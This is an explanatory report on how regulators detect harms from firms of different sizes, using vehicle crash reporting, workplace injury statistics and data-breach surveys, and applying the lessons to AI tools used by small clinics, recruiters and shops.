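For automated driving, the company must also report crashes where a vehicle had to be towed, and send monthly reports on many minor ones. A customer's complaint, a lawsuit or a news story is enough to start the reporting period, even if the company hasn't checked the facts yet. The maximum fine is $27,874 a day for each violation, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

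The order requires reports only from the companies it names, currently 106, and not from drivers, independent dealers or government bodies. NHTSA considered changing the order this year but left it unchanged, according to its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*. The agency expects up to about 3,700 driver-assistance reports a year from 43 companies.

The agency warns that these reports can't be used to rank companies. Some cars send data to the manufacturer within moments of a crash. Others record little and send nothing, so the manufacturer may hear about a crash only if the owner gets in touch, and may never learn that driver assistance was on. A manufacturer whose cars send data automatically may therefore report more crashes because it knows about more of them, according to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*.

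The effect could be large enough to reverse a ranking. Suppose, using invented figures, that two manufacturers each have a million cars on the road and their customers use driver assistance equally often.

| | Good telemetry | Little telemetry |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes that should be reported | 200 | 400 |
| Share the manufacturer learns about | 95% | 15% |
| Crashes reported | 190 | 60 |

The second manufacturer's system is twice as dangerous as the first's, but the first manufacturer reports more than three times as many crashes. If a newspaper published only the last row, readers could wrongly conclude that the first manufacturer's system is the more dangerous one.

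In the agency's first data, released in June 2022, Tesla accounted for 273 of the 392 reported crashes involving driver-assistance systems. Tesla's cars send the company unusually detailed data, so its high count was probably due in part to better detection. Heavy use of its system or real faults may also have contributed. The published reports don't contain enough information to separate these explanations, because companies don't have to state how many vehicles they have on the road or how far those vehicles travel.

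A company could improve its apparent record by collecting less data, because the order requires companies to report what they learn but not to seek further details. Manufacturers have other reasons to keep telemetry, such as finding faults and proving that a driver ignored a warning. But a manufacturer that saw its competitors praised for low numbers might reasonably question spending money to record its own crashes.

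Reporting a crash to the agency doesn't make the details public either. Companies can ask the agency to withhold the system's version, whether it was operating in conditions it was designed for, and the description of what happened. In two fatal crashes, Teslas with driver assistance on were stopped in live traffic lanes, and Tesla redacted the reasons (Popa, 2026, *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*). Investigators later found three more fatal crashes in the redacted records (Hill and Parkinson, 2026, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*).

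Comments sent to the agency suggested that smaller companies need less time than large manufacturers for each report under this order, which fits the agency's view that smaller companies run closely monitored fleets. A start-up testing 20 driverless cars probably watches every journey, while a large manufacturer has sold millions of cars to people who may never contact it again. A small firm can detect nearly all its harms if it has few machines and good data from each.

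The order also covers small suppliers, whereas NHTSA's older early-warning rules don't require manufacturers with low sales to report injuries. The order names comma.ai, a company far smaller than Tesla. Comma.ai's openpilot software adds driver assistance to other manufacturers' cars. In September, NHTSA opened an investigation into openpilot after five crashes into stopped vehicles killed three people and injured 11 others (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*).

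### Applying these rules to small firms that use AI

Lawmakers could adapt any of these arrangements for AI in small firms. For example, they might want to cover the AI assistant that 4,000 small firms share and that harms about 1,200 people a year.

Under rules like those for medical devices, a small firm would have no duty to report, but the supplier would have to report every serious harm it heard about. With the invented shares used earlier, the firms would recognise about one harm in six, or 192 a year. If half of those led to a call to the supplier, the supplier would have 96 cases to report. Small firms would have little to do, and an owner who is angry with the supplier has a reason to call. The system would fail if the supplier kept complaints to itself, as BioTE did with reports on its hormone pellets, or if owners feared that calling would expose their own part in the harm.

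A duty like section 15(b) would apply directly to all 4,000 firms. It might make an owner take a complaint more seriously, especially if the duty also covered what the owner should have known. But an authority can't easily inspect 4,000 clinics and shops, and an owner who has never heard of the duty won't follow it. Such a duty would probably work best as a backup to the supplier's duty, for cases where the supplier has disappeared or is abroad.

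Hospital sampling could detect a case like the clinic patient's heart attack if it covered illnesses as well as injuries. A patient of the four-person clinic and a patient of the national chain might go to the same emergency department, where a nurse could ask both whether an app or chatbot had advised them to wait. Both would be equally likely to be sampled. To find harms from AI used by recruiters or law practices, researchers would need to sample people elsewhere, such as at an employment tribunal or an eviction court.

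The order on cars suggests the biggest change, because a supplier that can read its assistant's chat logs doesn't need the clinic to notice anything. It could search the conversations from all 4,000 firms for messages about chest pain and check how the assistant replied. The deployer's size would then hardly affect detection. Privacy law might limit the search, though, and the supplier would still need to find out what happened to the patient. Like the maker of a car without telemetry, the supplier would receive no data from an assistant that runs entirely on the clinic's own computer.

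If the authority then published the number of incidents for each supplier, the supplier that searched its logs most carefully would probably have the highest number. The numbers would be easier to compare if every supplier also had to state how many conversations its assistant handled and how many of those the supplier checked.

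## Workplace injuries and data breaches, counted by size of firm

Regulators of medicines, devices and cars seldom record the size of the firm behind a report, but American statisticians have sorted workplace injuries by size of employer for decades. In 2006, workplaces with 1 to 10 workers reported 1.9 injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers, a surprisingly low rate compared with 5.5 for those with 50 to 249, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational injuries and illnesses and establishment size* (2007). Taken at face value, these figures mean that the smallest workplaces were much safer than mid-sized ones, with about a third of the rate of injury and illness.

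### Fewer injuries but more deaths

Small workplaces report lower injury rates, but Oleinick, Gluck and Guire (1995), in *Establishment size and risk of occupational injury*, noted that they had higher death rates in mining, construction, manufacturing and transport. Their injured workers also missed more work. It is hard to see why small workplaces would have more deaths per worker but far fewer injuries, so many of their injuries may go unreported.

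Oleinick and colleagues checked whether small workplaces had low injury rates because they employed different kinds of people, had different kinds of injury or had lower staff turnover, since new workers get hurt more often. None of these explained the low rates, which left under-reporting as "a substantial possibility". If the true injury rate in workplaces with fewer than 50 workers was the same as in mid-sized ones, the 1986 survey could have missed 54,000 injuries in Michigan.

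This comparison of deaths with lesser harms, suggested earlier for AI incidents, points to under-reporting of injuries by small employers. But large companies had probably been leaving out injuries too, because their reported injury rate rose remarkably after the government imposed stiff fines for failing to keep injury records.

### Matching two lists

The injury rates come from the Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses, in which the Bureau asks a sample of workplaces each year for the cases in their injury logs. To find cases that employers leave out, most researchers have compared the survey with claims for workers' compensation, the insurance that pays an injured worker's medical bills and part of any lost wages.

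Record linkage means working out which entries on two lists describe the same event. Wuellner, Adams and Bonauto (2016), in *Unreported Workers' Compensation Claims to the BLS Survey of Occupational Injuries*, did this for Washington State for 2003 to 2011:

1. They took about 40,000 responses from workplaces to the survey and used unemployment insurance records to find out who worked there.
2. They found 631,148 compensation claims from those workers.
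3. A program compared names, birth dates and injury dates. It first looked for exact matches and then accepted looser ones, such as a surname with a different spelling but the same sound. Staff reviewed the possible matches.
4. They removed claims that didn't belong in the survey, such as those where nobody missed work. That left 55,745.

The survey included 66% of these claims, or about 70% after weighting to represent all the state's workplaces. Of the survey's cases, 96% had a matching claim.

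*Piecing the Puzzle*, a summary of the Washington research, reports that about one in five claims for lost work time probably didn't belong in the survey because the worker's absence began too late. Without the last step, researchers would wrongly count these claims as cases that employers failed to report.

Linkage still can't find an injury that is on neither list. Capture–recapture, a method first used to count wild animals, estimates how many such cases there are. Suppose list A has 60 injuries, list B has 50, and 30 are on both, so the lists contain 80 different injuries. List A has 30 of the 50 injuries on list B, or 60%. If it also has 60% of all other injuries, its 60 cases must be 60% of the total:

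60 × 50 ÷ 30 = 100

The estimate is therefore that 20 injuries are on neither list.

### When both lists miss the same cases

This works only if being on one list doesn't change an injury's chance of being on the other. With workplace injuries it usually does. Boden, in *Capture-Recapture Estimates of Nonfatal Workplace Injuries and Illnesses*, explains that the same person may fill in the survey and handle compensation claims. An injury that a worker never mentions to a supervisor will also rarely get onto either list. Suppose that, besides the 100 injuries above, another 40 workers got hurt and told nobody. The true total would be 140, but the lists would be the same and the estimate would still be 100.

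Statisticians measure this dependence with an odds ratio. It is the odds that a case on list B is also on list A, divided by the odds that a case not on list B is on list A. A ratio of 1 means the lists are independent. In the example, the number of injuries on neither list is 20 times the odds ratio.

| Odds ratio | Injuries on neither list | Estimated total | Share on list A |
|---|---|---|---|
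| 1 | 20 | 100 | 60% |
| 3 | 60 | 140 | 43% |
| 5 | 100 | 180 | 33% |

Two lists aren't enough to tell which row is right, so Boden and Ozonoff (2008), in *Capture–Recapture Estimates of Nonfatal Workplace Injuries and Illnesses*, tried all three ratios on linked records from six states. They estimated that the survey missed almost 340,000 injuries over four years if the lists were independent, and more than 610,000 if the odds ratio was 5. In California, Boden found that the assumption about dependence between the lists affected the estimates more than any other he tested.

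Matching errors have the opposite effect. If misspelt names hid five of the 30 matches in the example, the estimate would be 60 × 50 ÷ 25 = 120, which is too high.

Capture–recapture on the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor would face severe dependence, because both get most of their material from the news. A harm at a small clinic that no journalist covered would be missing from both. The two lists might overlap a lot, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that together they included nearly every harm. Wuellner and colleagues decided against capture–recapture for a similar reason, since nearly all the survey's cases were already on the list of claims.

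### Small builders or large builders

The strongest claim that small firms under-report comes from construction. Dong, Fujimoto and colleagues (2011), in *Injury Underreporting Among Small Establishments in the Construction Industry*, compared the share of deaths, workers and recorded injuries at workplaces of different sizes. These are the shares for the smallest workplaces in 2006:

| | Share at the smallest construction workplaces |
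|---|---|
| Deaths | 46% |
| Workers, according to a survey of households | 37% |
| Workers, according to business records | 23% |
| Recorded injuries that caused missed work | 19% |

The business records cover workplaces with 1 to 9 workers, and the other rows cover 1 to 10. Dong and colleagues suspect that the two figures for workers differ partly because some small builders wrongly list employees as self-employed, which would leave those workers out of the injury survey.

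Dong and colleagues estimated that the survey missed between 13,400 and 42,300 injuries a year at small construction workplaces, depending on the share of injuries they attributed to those workplaces. The survey seemed to include only about a quarter of the injuries to Hispanic workers there. The estimates of missed injuries may be too low, because Dong and colleagues applied the shares to the recorded total, which leaves out the missed injuries. If small builders really had 46% of injuries and larger builders reported all of theirs, the survey would have missed nearly 80,000 a year.

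But this method compares only totals and doesn't trace individual injuries. The size of the workplace was unknown for about 23% of deaths. Small builders might also do more deadly work, such as roofing, in which case their share of deaths would overstate their share of injuries. The gap is only four percentage points when measured against the business records.

Wuellner and colleagues, who did trace individual injuries, found the reverse in construction. They calculated how common unreported claims were in each group compared with manufacturing workplaces of 250 or more workers, after allowing for the year, the kind of injury and some features of the survey. A ratio of 2 means that the share of claims left out was twice as high. These are some of the results:

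| Industry | Under 50 workers | 50–249 workers | 250 or more workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 0.91 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Construction | 1.03 | 1.26 | 2.05 |
| Education | 2.47 | 1.54 | 0.61 |
| Health care and social assistance | 1.31 | 1.10 | 1.09 |
| Professional and business services | 1.75 | 1.50 | 1.58 |
| Retail | 1.23 | 1.16 | 1.34 |

If large manufacturers left out 20% of claims, for example, small education employers would have left out about 49% and large construction employers about 41%. The figure for small education employers is rough because it is based on few claims, and the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 4.

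The last three rows matter most for clinics, law practices, recruiters and shops. In health care and professional services, the difference between small and large workplaces could have been due to chance. Small shops seemed to report slightly better than large ones. Industry mattered more than size, and professional services reported poorly at every size.

Across all industries, the survey generally included a larger share of claims from larger workplaces, though the share did not rise steadily with size. It was 69% for workplaces with 1 to 10 workers, 61% for those with 11 to 49, and 86% for those with 1,000 or more.

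### Why the studies disagree

Wuellner and colleagues suggest one explanation themselves. Earlier research found that workers in small workplaces are less likely to claim compensation. Those who do claim may have worse injuries, which employers are more likely to report. An employer could therefore look good in a study of claims because most of its injuries never became claims. Here is an invented example:

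| | Small builders | Large builders |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries | 100 | 100 |
| Injuries that lead to a claim | 40 | 80 |
| Claims that are also in the survey | 30 | 48 |
| Share of claims in the survey | 75% | 60% |
| Share of all injuries in the survey | 30% | 48% |

Small builders do better in the fourth row and worse in the fifth. Dong and colleagues tried to estimate something like the fifth row, and Wuellner and colleagues measured the fourth, so both could be right.

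The kind of injury probably matters too. Pierce, Nestoriak and Boden found in *Using Capture‐Recapture Analysis to Identify Factors Associated with Differential Reporting* that, in Wisconsin, the survey was more likely to include fractures than inflammation or carpal tunnel syndrome, a wrist condition that can develop slowly. It is easier to connect a broken leg to a fall at work than a sore wrist to years of typing.

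Large builders also have a particular reason to keep their recorded injury rates low. Clients often compare contractors' injury rates when they award work, so a contractor that records every injury may lose business to one that doesn't. If clients chose recruiters or clinics by their number of recorded AI incidents, the larger ones that compete for big contracts might have the same incentive.

Another difficulty is that both studies mostly measure the size of a workplace, not of the whole company. A four-person branch of a national chain can count as small, just like an independent four-person clinic. Wuellner and colleagues found that the survey included 57% of claims from workplaces that were one of several belonging to an employer, and 78% of claims from workplaces that covered the whole employer. After they adjusted for size and industry, unreported claims were still 13% more common at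 the branches. The record-keeper at head office may not hear about an injury at a branch, though some of the gap may come from matching claims to the wrong branch. An independent clinic could therefore report its injuries more completely than a branch of the same size.

The comparison by industry also leaves out many of the largest employers. About 400 of Washington's employer accounts are self-insured, and Wuellner and colleagues excluded their claims because the records had less detail. Including those claims could have raised or lowered the ratios for large workplaces.

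### Employers that need not keep a record

Dong and colleagues explain that employers with ten or fewer workers don't have to keep an injury log unless the Bureau selects them for its survey. During the years Wuellner and colleagues studied, federal rules also exempted doctors' and dentists' offices, but Washington State required them to keep logs.

In Washington, the survey included 65% of claims from workplaces that were usually exempt from keeping a log and 72% of claims from the rest. That gap is modest, but the exempt workplaces had to keep a log for the year they were surveyed, so the comparison shows the effect of having little practice at keeping records. In an ordinary year they may have no log, which would leave a later investigator with much less to look at.

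Checks on the records have also tended to skip the smallest employers. When Dong and colleagues wrote, the federal regulator's audits of injury logs left out small construction workplaces. The regulator also chose industries to audit by their reported injury rates, so an industry that hid its injuries was less likely to be audited. *Under-reporting of non-fatal occupational injuries among precarious and non-precarious workers in Sweden* also excluded people who worked in small companies.

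### Who obeys the severe-injury rule

Since January 2015, American employers, however small, have had to tell the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator, within 24 hours when an employee loses an eye, has an amputation or is admitted to hospital because of a work injury. They must report a death within eight hours.

OSHA received 10,388 reports of severe injuries in the first year of its reporting rule. *Year One of OSHA's Severe Injury Reporting Program* (Michaels, 2016) estimated that employers had failed to report perhaps half of all severe injuries, or more. Michaels, who ran the agency, also noted that most reports came from large employers and concluded that many small and mid-sized employers didn't know about the rule. The count alone doesn't support that conclusion, because large firms have more than half of American jobs and might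 well send most of the reports even if firms of every size complied equally.

Michigan offers a much better test, because hospitals there must also report work injuries. Rosenman, Reilly and Wang (2022), in *Evaluation of the Characteristics of Workers Injured on the Job Requiring Hospitalization*, matched the two sets of reports for 2016 to 2018. Employers had reported 1,260 hospital stays and hospitals had reported 2,238. Together these covered 2,887 different cases, of which employers had reported 43.6%. The share was 68.4% for companies with 250 or more employees and 32.9% for those with ten or fewer.

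The totals imply that 611 cases were on both lists, so capture–recapture gives:

1,260 × 2,238 ÷ 611 ≈ 4,615

That means about 1,730 cases were on neither list, which is in the middle of Rosenman and colleagues' estimate of 1,505 to 1,953. If so, employers reported about 27% of all the hospital stays.

The gap between large and small companies would also be wider than it first seems. The figures imply that hospitals reported about 48% of cases. If hospitals reported the same share whatever the size of the employer, the largest companies reported about 51% of their cases and the smallest about 19%. The ratio between them rises from 2.1 to 2.7 because more of the cases that nobody reported would have happened at companies that rarely report.

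The comparison with hospital records is the best evidence from workplace injuries that small firms report less. Every case was serious enough for a hospital stay, so severity varies less than it does across all injuries, and the hospitals' list doesn't depend on the employer noticing or admitting an injury. But part of the gap by size may come from the kind of work small firms do, since reporting also varied by industry. Employers reported 64.7% of their known cases in manufacturing, 20.8% in hotels and restaurants, and 8.2% in farming, forestry and fishing.

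When injuries went unreported, the hazards often remained. Inspectors visited 465 workplaces after a worker was hospitalized, often months later, and 246 of the employers had still not fixed the hazard. At one construction company, a roofer broke a leg in a 22-foot fall onto a concrete driveway. When inspectors came 181 days later, the company still wasn't protecting workers on steep roofs from falling.

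Michaels thought some employers stayed silent because they expected silence to cost them little. OSHA had recently raised the usual penalty for not reporting from $1,000 to as much as $7,000. At the 2% chance of discovery used earlier for the small clinic, a $7,000 penalty would cost an employer $140 on average if OSHA always imposed it. But auditors who examined 21 late reports found that OSHA should have penalised the employer in 17 of them (Department of Labor Office of Inspector General, *OSHA Needs to Improve the Guidance for Its Fatality and Severe Injury*, 2018).

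Some OSHA officials told the auditors that they could rely only on what employers reported. Others checked news stories, compensation claims or information from local authorities. The Massachusetts health department checked 120 of the most serious amputations in compensation records and found that employers had reported only 38 of them to OSHA.

OSHA sent postcards about the rule to employers that had not previously had to keep records. But it then cut the specialist jobs responsible for this kind of outreach, and most of its local offices had no staff or budget for it.

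From incomplete reports, OSHA's Atlanta office noticed that many workers in supermarket delis and restaurants were losing fingertips to food slicers. No single small employer could have seen this pattern. The office sent safety advice to more than 3,000 locations, from national supermarkets to individually owned groceries.

### Data breaches that firms notice

Injured workers normally know they are hurt, even if they don't tell anyone, but a firm may never find out that somebody has copied its customers' records. Data breaches therefore make it easier to distinguish failing to notice a harm from failing to report it.

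Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology surveys firms about cyber security breaches every year. For its *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), interviewers questioned 2,112 businesses, more than half of them micro firms. According to the department's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026 technical report*, the sample is random and meant to represent firms of all sizes, whereas some other surveys leave out the smallest.

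| Size of firm | Identified a breach or attack in the past year | Has a formal plan for responding | Acted to prevent another, if it had one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micro | 42% | 21% | 58% |
| Small | 46% | Not given | 69% |
| Medium | 65% | 57% | 74% |
| Large | 69% | 76% | 84% |
| All | 43% | 25% | 61% |

Among businesses that had identified a breach or attack, 40% reported the most disruptive one to somebody outside the firm. DSIT doesn't break this figure down by size of firm, and it analyses little of this part of the survey by size because the groups are very small. The sample included only 155 large firms, of which about 100 would have had a breach to report.

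DSIT suggests that small firms may identify fewer breaches because they have less sophisticated monitoring. That is plausible, but large firms also have more staff for attackers to target. Phishing, in which criminals send staff fraudulent emails or lure them to fake websites, is by far the most common attack. If 42% of five-person firms had an attack in a year and each employee added the same independent risk, that risk would be about 10% per person, and practically every firm with 250 staff would have had an attack. Only 69% of large firms identified one, so either the risk doesn't grow with staff in this simple way or large firms also miss many attacks.

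The 40% figure can't settle how fully small firms report breaches, because it covers only firms that noticed one. Suppose that 80 out of every 100 firms really had a breach, whatever their size, and that 40% of those that noticed it told somebody outside:

| Out of 100 firms | Small | Large |
|---|---|---|
| Had a breach (assumed) | 80 | 80 |
| Noticed it (from the survey) | 46 | 69 |
| Told somebody outside | 18 | 28 |
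| Share of firms with a breach that told somebody | 23% | 35% |

A survey that asked firms only whether they told outsiders about the breaches they knew of would show a rate of 40% in both groups, suggesting that size made no difference. But among all firms that had a breach, large ones would be 1.5 times as likely as small ones to tell outsiders. Training small firms to report would not close that gap, which arises because they less often know they had a breach.

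Businesses that tell somebody outside the firm also seldom tell a regulator. Among those that told anyone beyond an IT provider or parent company, 26% told a bank or card company, 6% told the police and 2% told the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law. A researcher with only the regulator's files would see very little of what firms had noticed.

Failing to report a breach is often harmless. Of the firms that didn't report their most disruptive breach, 72% said it wasn't significant enough, and they were often right, since the typical breach cost nothing. Another 10% didn't know whom to tell. In a separate interview, someone at a small charity that had paid a fraudulent invoice said, "I didn't know I had to report it."

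Few firms seem prepared for security problems with AI. About 31% of businesses were using AI, adopting it or considering it, and only 24% of those had security practices to manage its risks.

The survey's trend, like its differences by size, is hard to interpret because firms can report only the breaches they notice. The share of businesses that identified a breach or attack fell from 50% to 43% between the 2024 and 2025 surveys and has stayed there. DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025* (2025) attributes the fall mainly to micro and small firms identifying fewer phishing attacks, while the rates for medium and large firms remained high. Small firms may have received fewer phishing emails, or their staff may have recognised fewer because the emails had become more convincing.

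## Ways to find harms without waiting for the small firm

A small firm can report only the harms it notices, and it might not report even those. Hospital records and opposing lawyers reveal some harms without the firm's help. With AI, the outsiders most likely to reveal harms are the supplier that runs the system, the insurer that pays a claim and the person harmed.

### What suppliers can see in their logs

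A usage log typically records each message, the AI's reply, the time and the customer's account. Suppose patients mention chest pain in 10,000 conversations a month across the 4,000 small firms that share an assistant, and the assistant wrongly tells the patient to wait in 500 of them. Each firm would have one such reply every eight months on average, while the supplier could find all 500 by searching the logs.

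But the log ends when the patient closes the chat. If 20 of the 500 patients were having a heart attack, the supplier couldn't tell which 20, because the harm happened later and somewhere else. It can count dangerous replies but not injuries. Those replies are still enough to fix the assistant, and the other 480 are useful evidence too. Safety researchers call them near misses, meaning events that could have caused harm but didn't. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm.

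Logs are less useful when the output looks normal. If a CV tool gives an applicant 41 points out of 100, the log doesn't show that she deserved 70 or that she is disabled. Trout and colleagues note that AI agents often produce plausible but wrong results instead of crashing.

Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) describe many such limits in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*. Their report for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, draws on 87 papers and three workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. It collects the difficulties that practitioners describe but doesn't measure how often monitoring fails.

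One difficulty is that each company involved has only part of the information. For the clinic's booking assistant, it might be divided like this:

| | Sees the chat | Knows which clinic it was | Learns what happened to the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of the underlying model | Often | Perhaps only the supplier's name | Hardly ever |
| Supplier of the assistant | Usually | Yes | Only if somebody complains |
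| Clinic | If somebody opens the log | Yes | Sometimes |
| Patient | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If the receptionist used a free chatbot through a personal account, the chatbot's developer would have the chat but might not know it came from a clinic.

Rao and colleagues point out that a supplier's logs may contain personal data it can't legally share without consent, and that promises to business customers may also prevent sharing. Removing names helps only partly, because times and details can still identify someone, such as the only person in a town who had a heart attack that week. Suppliers may be freer to search small firms' chats than large ones', because a hospital group can negotiate a contract that keeps the supplier out of its chats, while a small clinic probably accepts the standard terms.

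Monitoring by the supplier would cost each small firm little. If software and reviewers cost the supplier $400,000 a year and it had 4,000 customers, that would be $100 per firm. A clinic that paid someone $25 an hour to read its own chats for an hour a week would spend $1,300 a year. But workshop participants told NIST that suppliers have little incentive to build monitoring unless customers will pay for it. A supplier that looks for harm may also find evidence that people can use to sue it.

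### A lawsuit against one supplier

*Mobley v. Workday* shows how a claim against one supplier can expose a practice at many employers. Workday sells personnel software to more than 11,500 organisations, and some of the software's features use AI to assess job applicants. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday and says all of them rejected him. He sued Workday, alleging that its AI discriminated by race, age and disability.

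Each employer saw only one rejected applicant, but Mobley could see a long run of rejections from employers that shared a supplier. Such a run is suspicious, but it is weak evidence of bias. If an applicant has an independent 5% chance of an interview with each application, the probability of getting none from 100 applications is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. Among a million such applicants, about 6,000 would get no interviews by chance. To show bias, somebody has to compare older applicants with younger ones across many employers.

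In May 2025 the judge, Rita Lin, provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to pursue the age claim together. She treated the AI system as a single policy in the *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025). Whether the system disadvantaged older applicants was the same question at every employer, however much weight each employer gave to its output.

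Applicants then had to find out whether the employers they had applied to had used the AI. They had asked to choose from a list of Workday's customers, but Workday objected that this would be unfair to those customers, according to the trade publication HR Dive. Lin proposed another procedure in the same court's *Notice of Tentative Ruling* (2025). Applicants would enter the names of employers they had applied to since September 2020. An independent administrator would check the names against a confidential list of employers that had switched on the AI features, and tell applicants whether they could join. This could still miss small employers, because applicants probably forget their names sooner than those of famous companies.

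The case is still undecided. In March 2026 Lin ruled that job applicants can bring this kind of age claim, according to HR Dive (2026). In July she refused Workday an immediate appeal, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. More than 15,000 people have joined the case. On 10 November Workday asked her to break up this group and to reject wider classes that could include millions of applicants. The hearing is on 9 March 2027.

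Workday argues that employers make the hiring decisions and that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the 15,000. It also says applicants described the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on an AI feature as from nearly 500 that hadn't, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026).

That comparison is weaker than it looks, because people who joined the case after repeated rejections would report rejections from both groups of employers even if the AI had halved older applicants' chances. A better test would compare interview rates for older and younger applicants in each group. But Workday says the data the two sides have exchanged doesn't include ages. Workday also has bias-testing data, but according to Law360, Lin ruled in June that the company can withhold it from the applicants because attorney–client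 privilege protects it. A supplier can therefore be the only company able to test for a pattern across employers and still keep the results secret.

Workday mostly serves medium-sized and large organisations, so the case is only an indirect guide to small firms. But the same approach might work well for them. Few lawyers would sue a 12-person recruitment agency over one rejection, but a claim against the supplier of its CV tool could cover thousands of agencies. The agency might have to search for old application records when lawyers asked for them, and it could still be liable itself. Since October 2026 Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

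### What insurers learn from claims

An insurer also sees claims from many firms, and small firms have a reason to tell it about harm. If the patient who had the heart attack sues the clinic, the clinic has to report the claim and explain what happened if it wants its insurer to pay. The insurer can then compare the case with claims from other clinics. However, the clinic may not report small claims for fear of a higher premium.

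Trout and colleagues want insurers to pool such claims in a shared database. Each entry would include the product and its version, the underlying model, the kind of harm, the estimated loss and any known cause. One precedent is the Closed Claims Project, which pooled malpractice claims against anaesthesiologists. A single anaesthesiologist might see a particular fatal mistake once in a career, just as a small clinic might see one harmful reply from its AI assistant. The pooled claims led to safety measures that helped to reduce deaths sharply and made insurance cheaper.

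Claims are slow and incomplete evidence, though. Many end in private settlements, and lawsuits can take years. An applicant who doesn't know that software rejected her won't file a claim, and a firm may absorb a small loss itself. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that insurers have kept data to themselves for a pricing advantage and have sometimes helped customers hide damaging information. These admissions are more credible because Trout works for an AI insurance company and several co-authors work for insurers or brokers, but the same ties make the report's enthusiasm for insurance a little less credible.

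Harm from AI is hard to find even in insurers' files because most AI risk still falls under ordinary policies. An insurer might pay a claim for the heart attack and file it as ordinary negligence.

Exclusions for AI would remove much of the remaining evidence. If the clinic's policy excludes harm from AI, the clinic has little reason to claim, or it may be tempted to blame the receptionist. One widely used exclusion defines generative AI broadly enough to include most chatbots. Suppose the assistant that 4,000 firms share harms 1,200 people a year, and 5% of them would normally bring a claim that reaches an insurer. With invented figures, the effect might look like this:

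| Type of policy | Claims that reach insurers | Claims recorded as involving AI |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't mention AI | 60 | 15 |
| Excludes AI | 20 | 2 |
| Explicitly covers AI | 60 | 55 |

A narrower exclusion would remove cover only for faults in the underlying model, which could hit thousands of customers at once. The insurer would have a reason to investigate the cause. But Trout and colleagues warn that without proper logs, often nobody can tell whether the model or the firm's setup was to blame. The clinic would also lose cover for the faults it is least able to prevent.

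Policies that explicitly cover AI are still expensive and often narrow. In a survey that Trout and colleagues cite, more than two-thirds of business leaders said they would pay at least 10% more for such cover. For a clinic with a $4,000 premium, that would be at least $400 more a year. The clinic would also have to keep logs and answer the insurer's questions. Automated checks could reduce that work, as they have in cyber insurance, where they helped insurers cover more small and medium-sized firms.

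### Complaints from the people affected

People who suffer harm can report it themselves, but most complain to the firm. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, consumers with a product problem told the retailer or service provider 81% of the time, the manufacturer 26% and a government agency 10%.

Suppose 300 of the 1,200 people harmed by the shared assistant suspect it and behave the same way. About 243 would complain to one of the 4,000 firms, 78 to the supplier and 30 to a government agency. Thirty complaints about one product could be enough to start an investigation. But fewer complaints would reach the supplier, and fewer would name the product, because a patient may never learn who supplied the clinic's assistant, whereas a heater has its maker's name on it.

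Many people don't know that AI was involved. The applicants in *Mobley* needed a court's help to learn whether employers had switched the AI on. For hiring tools, EU law will require a notice that AI helped make a decision. Such notices would be more useful if they also included the product's name and where to complain.

For chatbots, the supplier could put a reporting link in every conversation, so that a patient could return to the chat and report a harm after leaving hospital. Wei and Heim note that China already requires providers of generative AI to give users a way to report problems. One link could serve all 4,000 firms, and each would have little to do beyond answering questions. A participant at the NIST workshops warned that people tend to ignore automated requests for feedback unless they are unhappy. That would distort a satisfaction survey, but it matters less when the aim is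 to find harm.

Staff can also report what they see, though many fear retaliation. An anonymous form may protect an employee of a national chain, but in a four-person clinic the doctor could probably guess who sent it.

Some public complaint systems leave out small firms by design. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau publishes complaints about banks and lenders, but as of 2025 its database left out complaints about banks with up to $10 billion in assets. The Bureau passed those on to other regulators. If a small bank's AI wrongly refused someone a loan, the complaint would not appear in the database. A researcher who didn't know the rule could conclude that small banks treat their customers better than large banks do.

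### How to design a reporting system

An authority could combine reports from all these people and companies, but it would have to decide what to ask of each. Wei and Heim studied nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare in the United States, and divided the design of a reporting system into seven choices. The last column shows one possible way to apply them to the clinic's booking assistant.

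| Choice | Options | For the booking assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Learning or accountability | Learning for clinics, accountability for the supplier |
| Who reports, and to whom | Companies, staff, users, victims and others; a regulator or another body | Supplier, clinic and patient, all through one contact point |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Safety |
| How far the danger has gone | From a flaw in the system to actual harm | Dangerous replies as well as injuries |
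| Enforcement | Mandatory or voluntary | Mandatory for the supplier, voluntary for the clinic |
| Reporter's identity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential for clinics and patients |
| What happens next | Sharing, publication, audit or regulatory action | A warning to every clinic with the same product |

Whether a reporting system is meant for learning or for accountability affects most of the other design choices. A clinic that expects to be fined for what it reports has less reason to report voluntarily. Wei and Heim found that few systems pursue both goals, and suggest that authorities may need a separate system for each.

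American aviation has the best-known system for learning from voluntary reports. Pilots and other staff send them to NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines. NASA removes identifying details, and with some exceptions the regulator can't use the reports to punish anyone. NASA has received more than two million reports since 1975. The railways copied this model, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined, and some of those later left because they thought it didn't work. Clinics and shops may be more like the railways, since their owners would have little to gain from joining a similar system.

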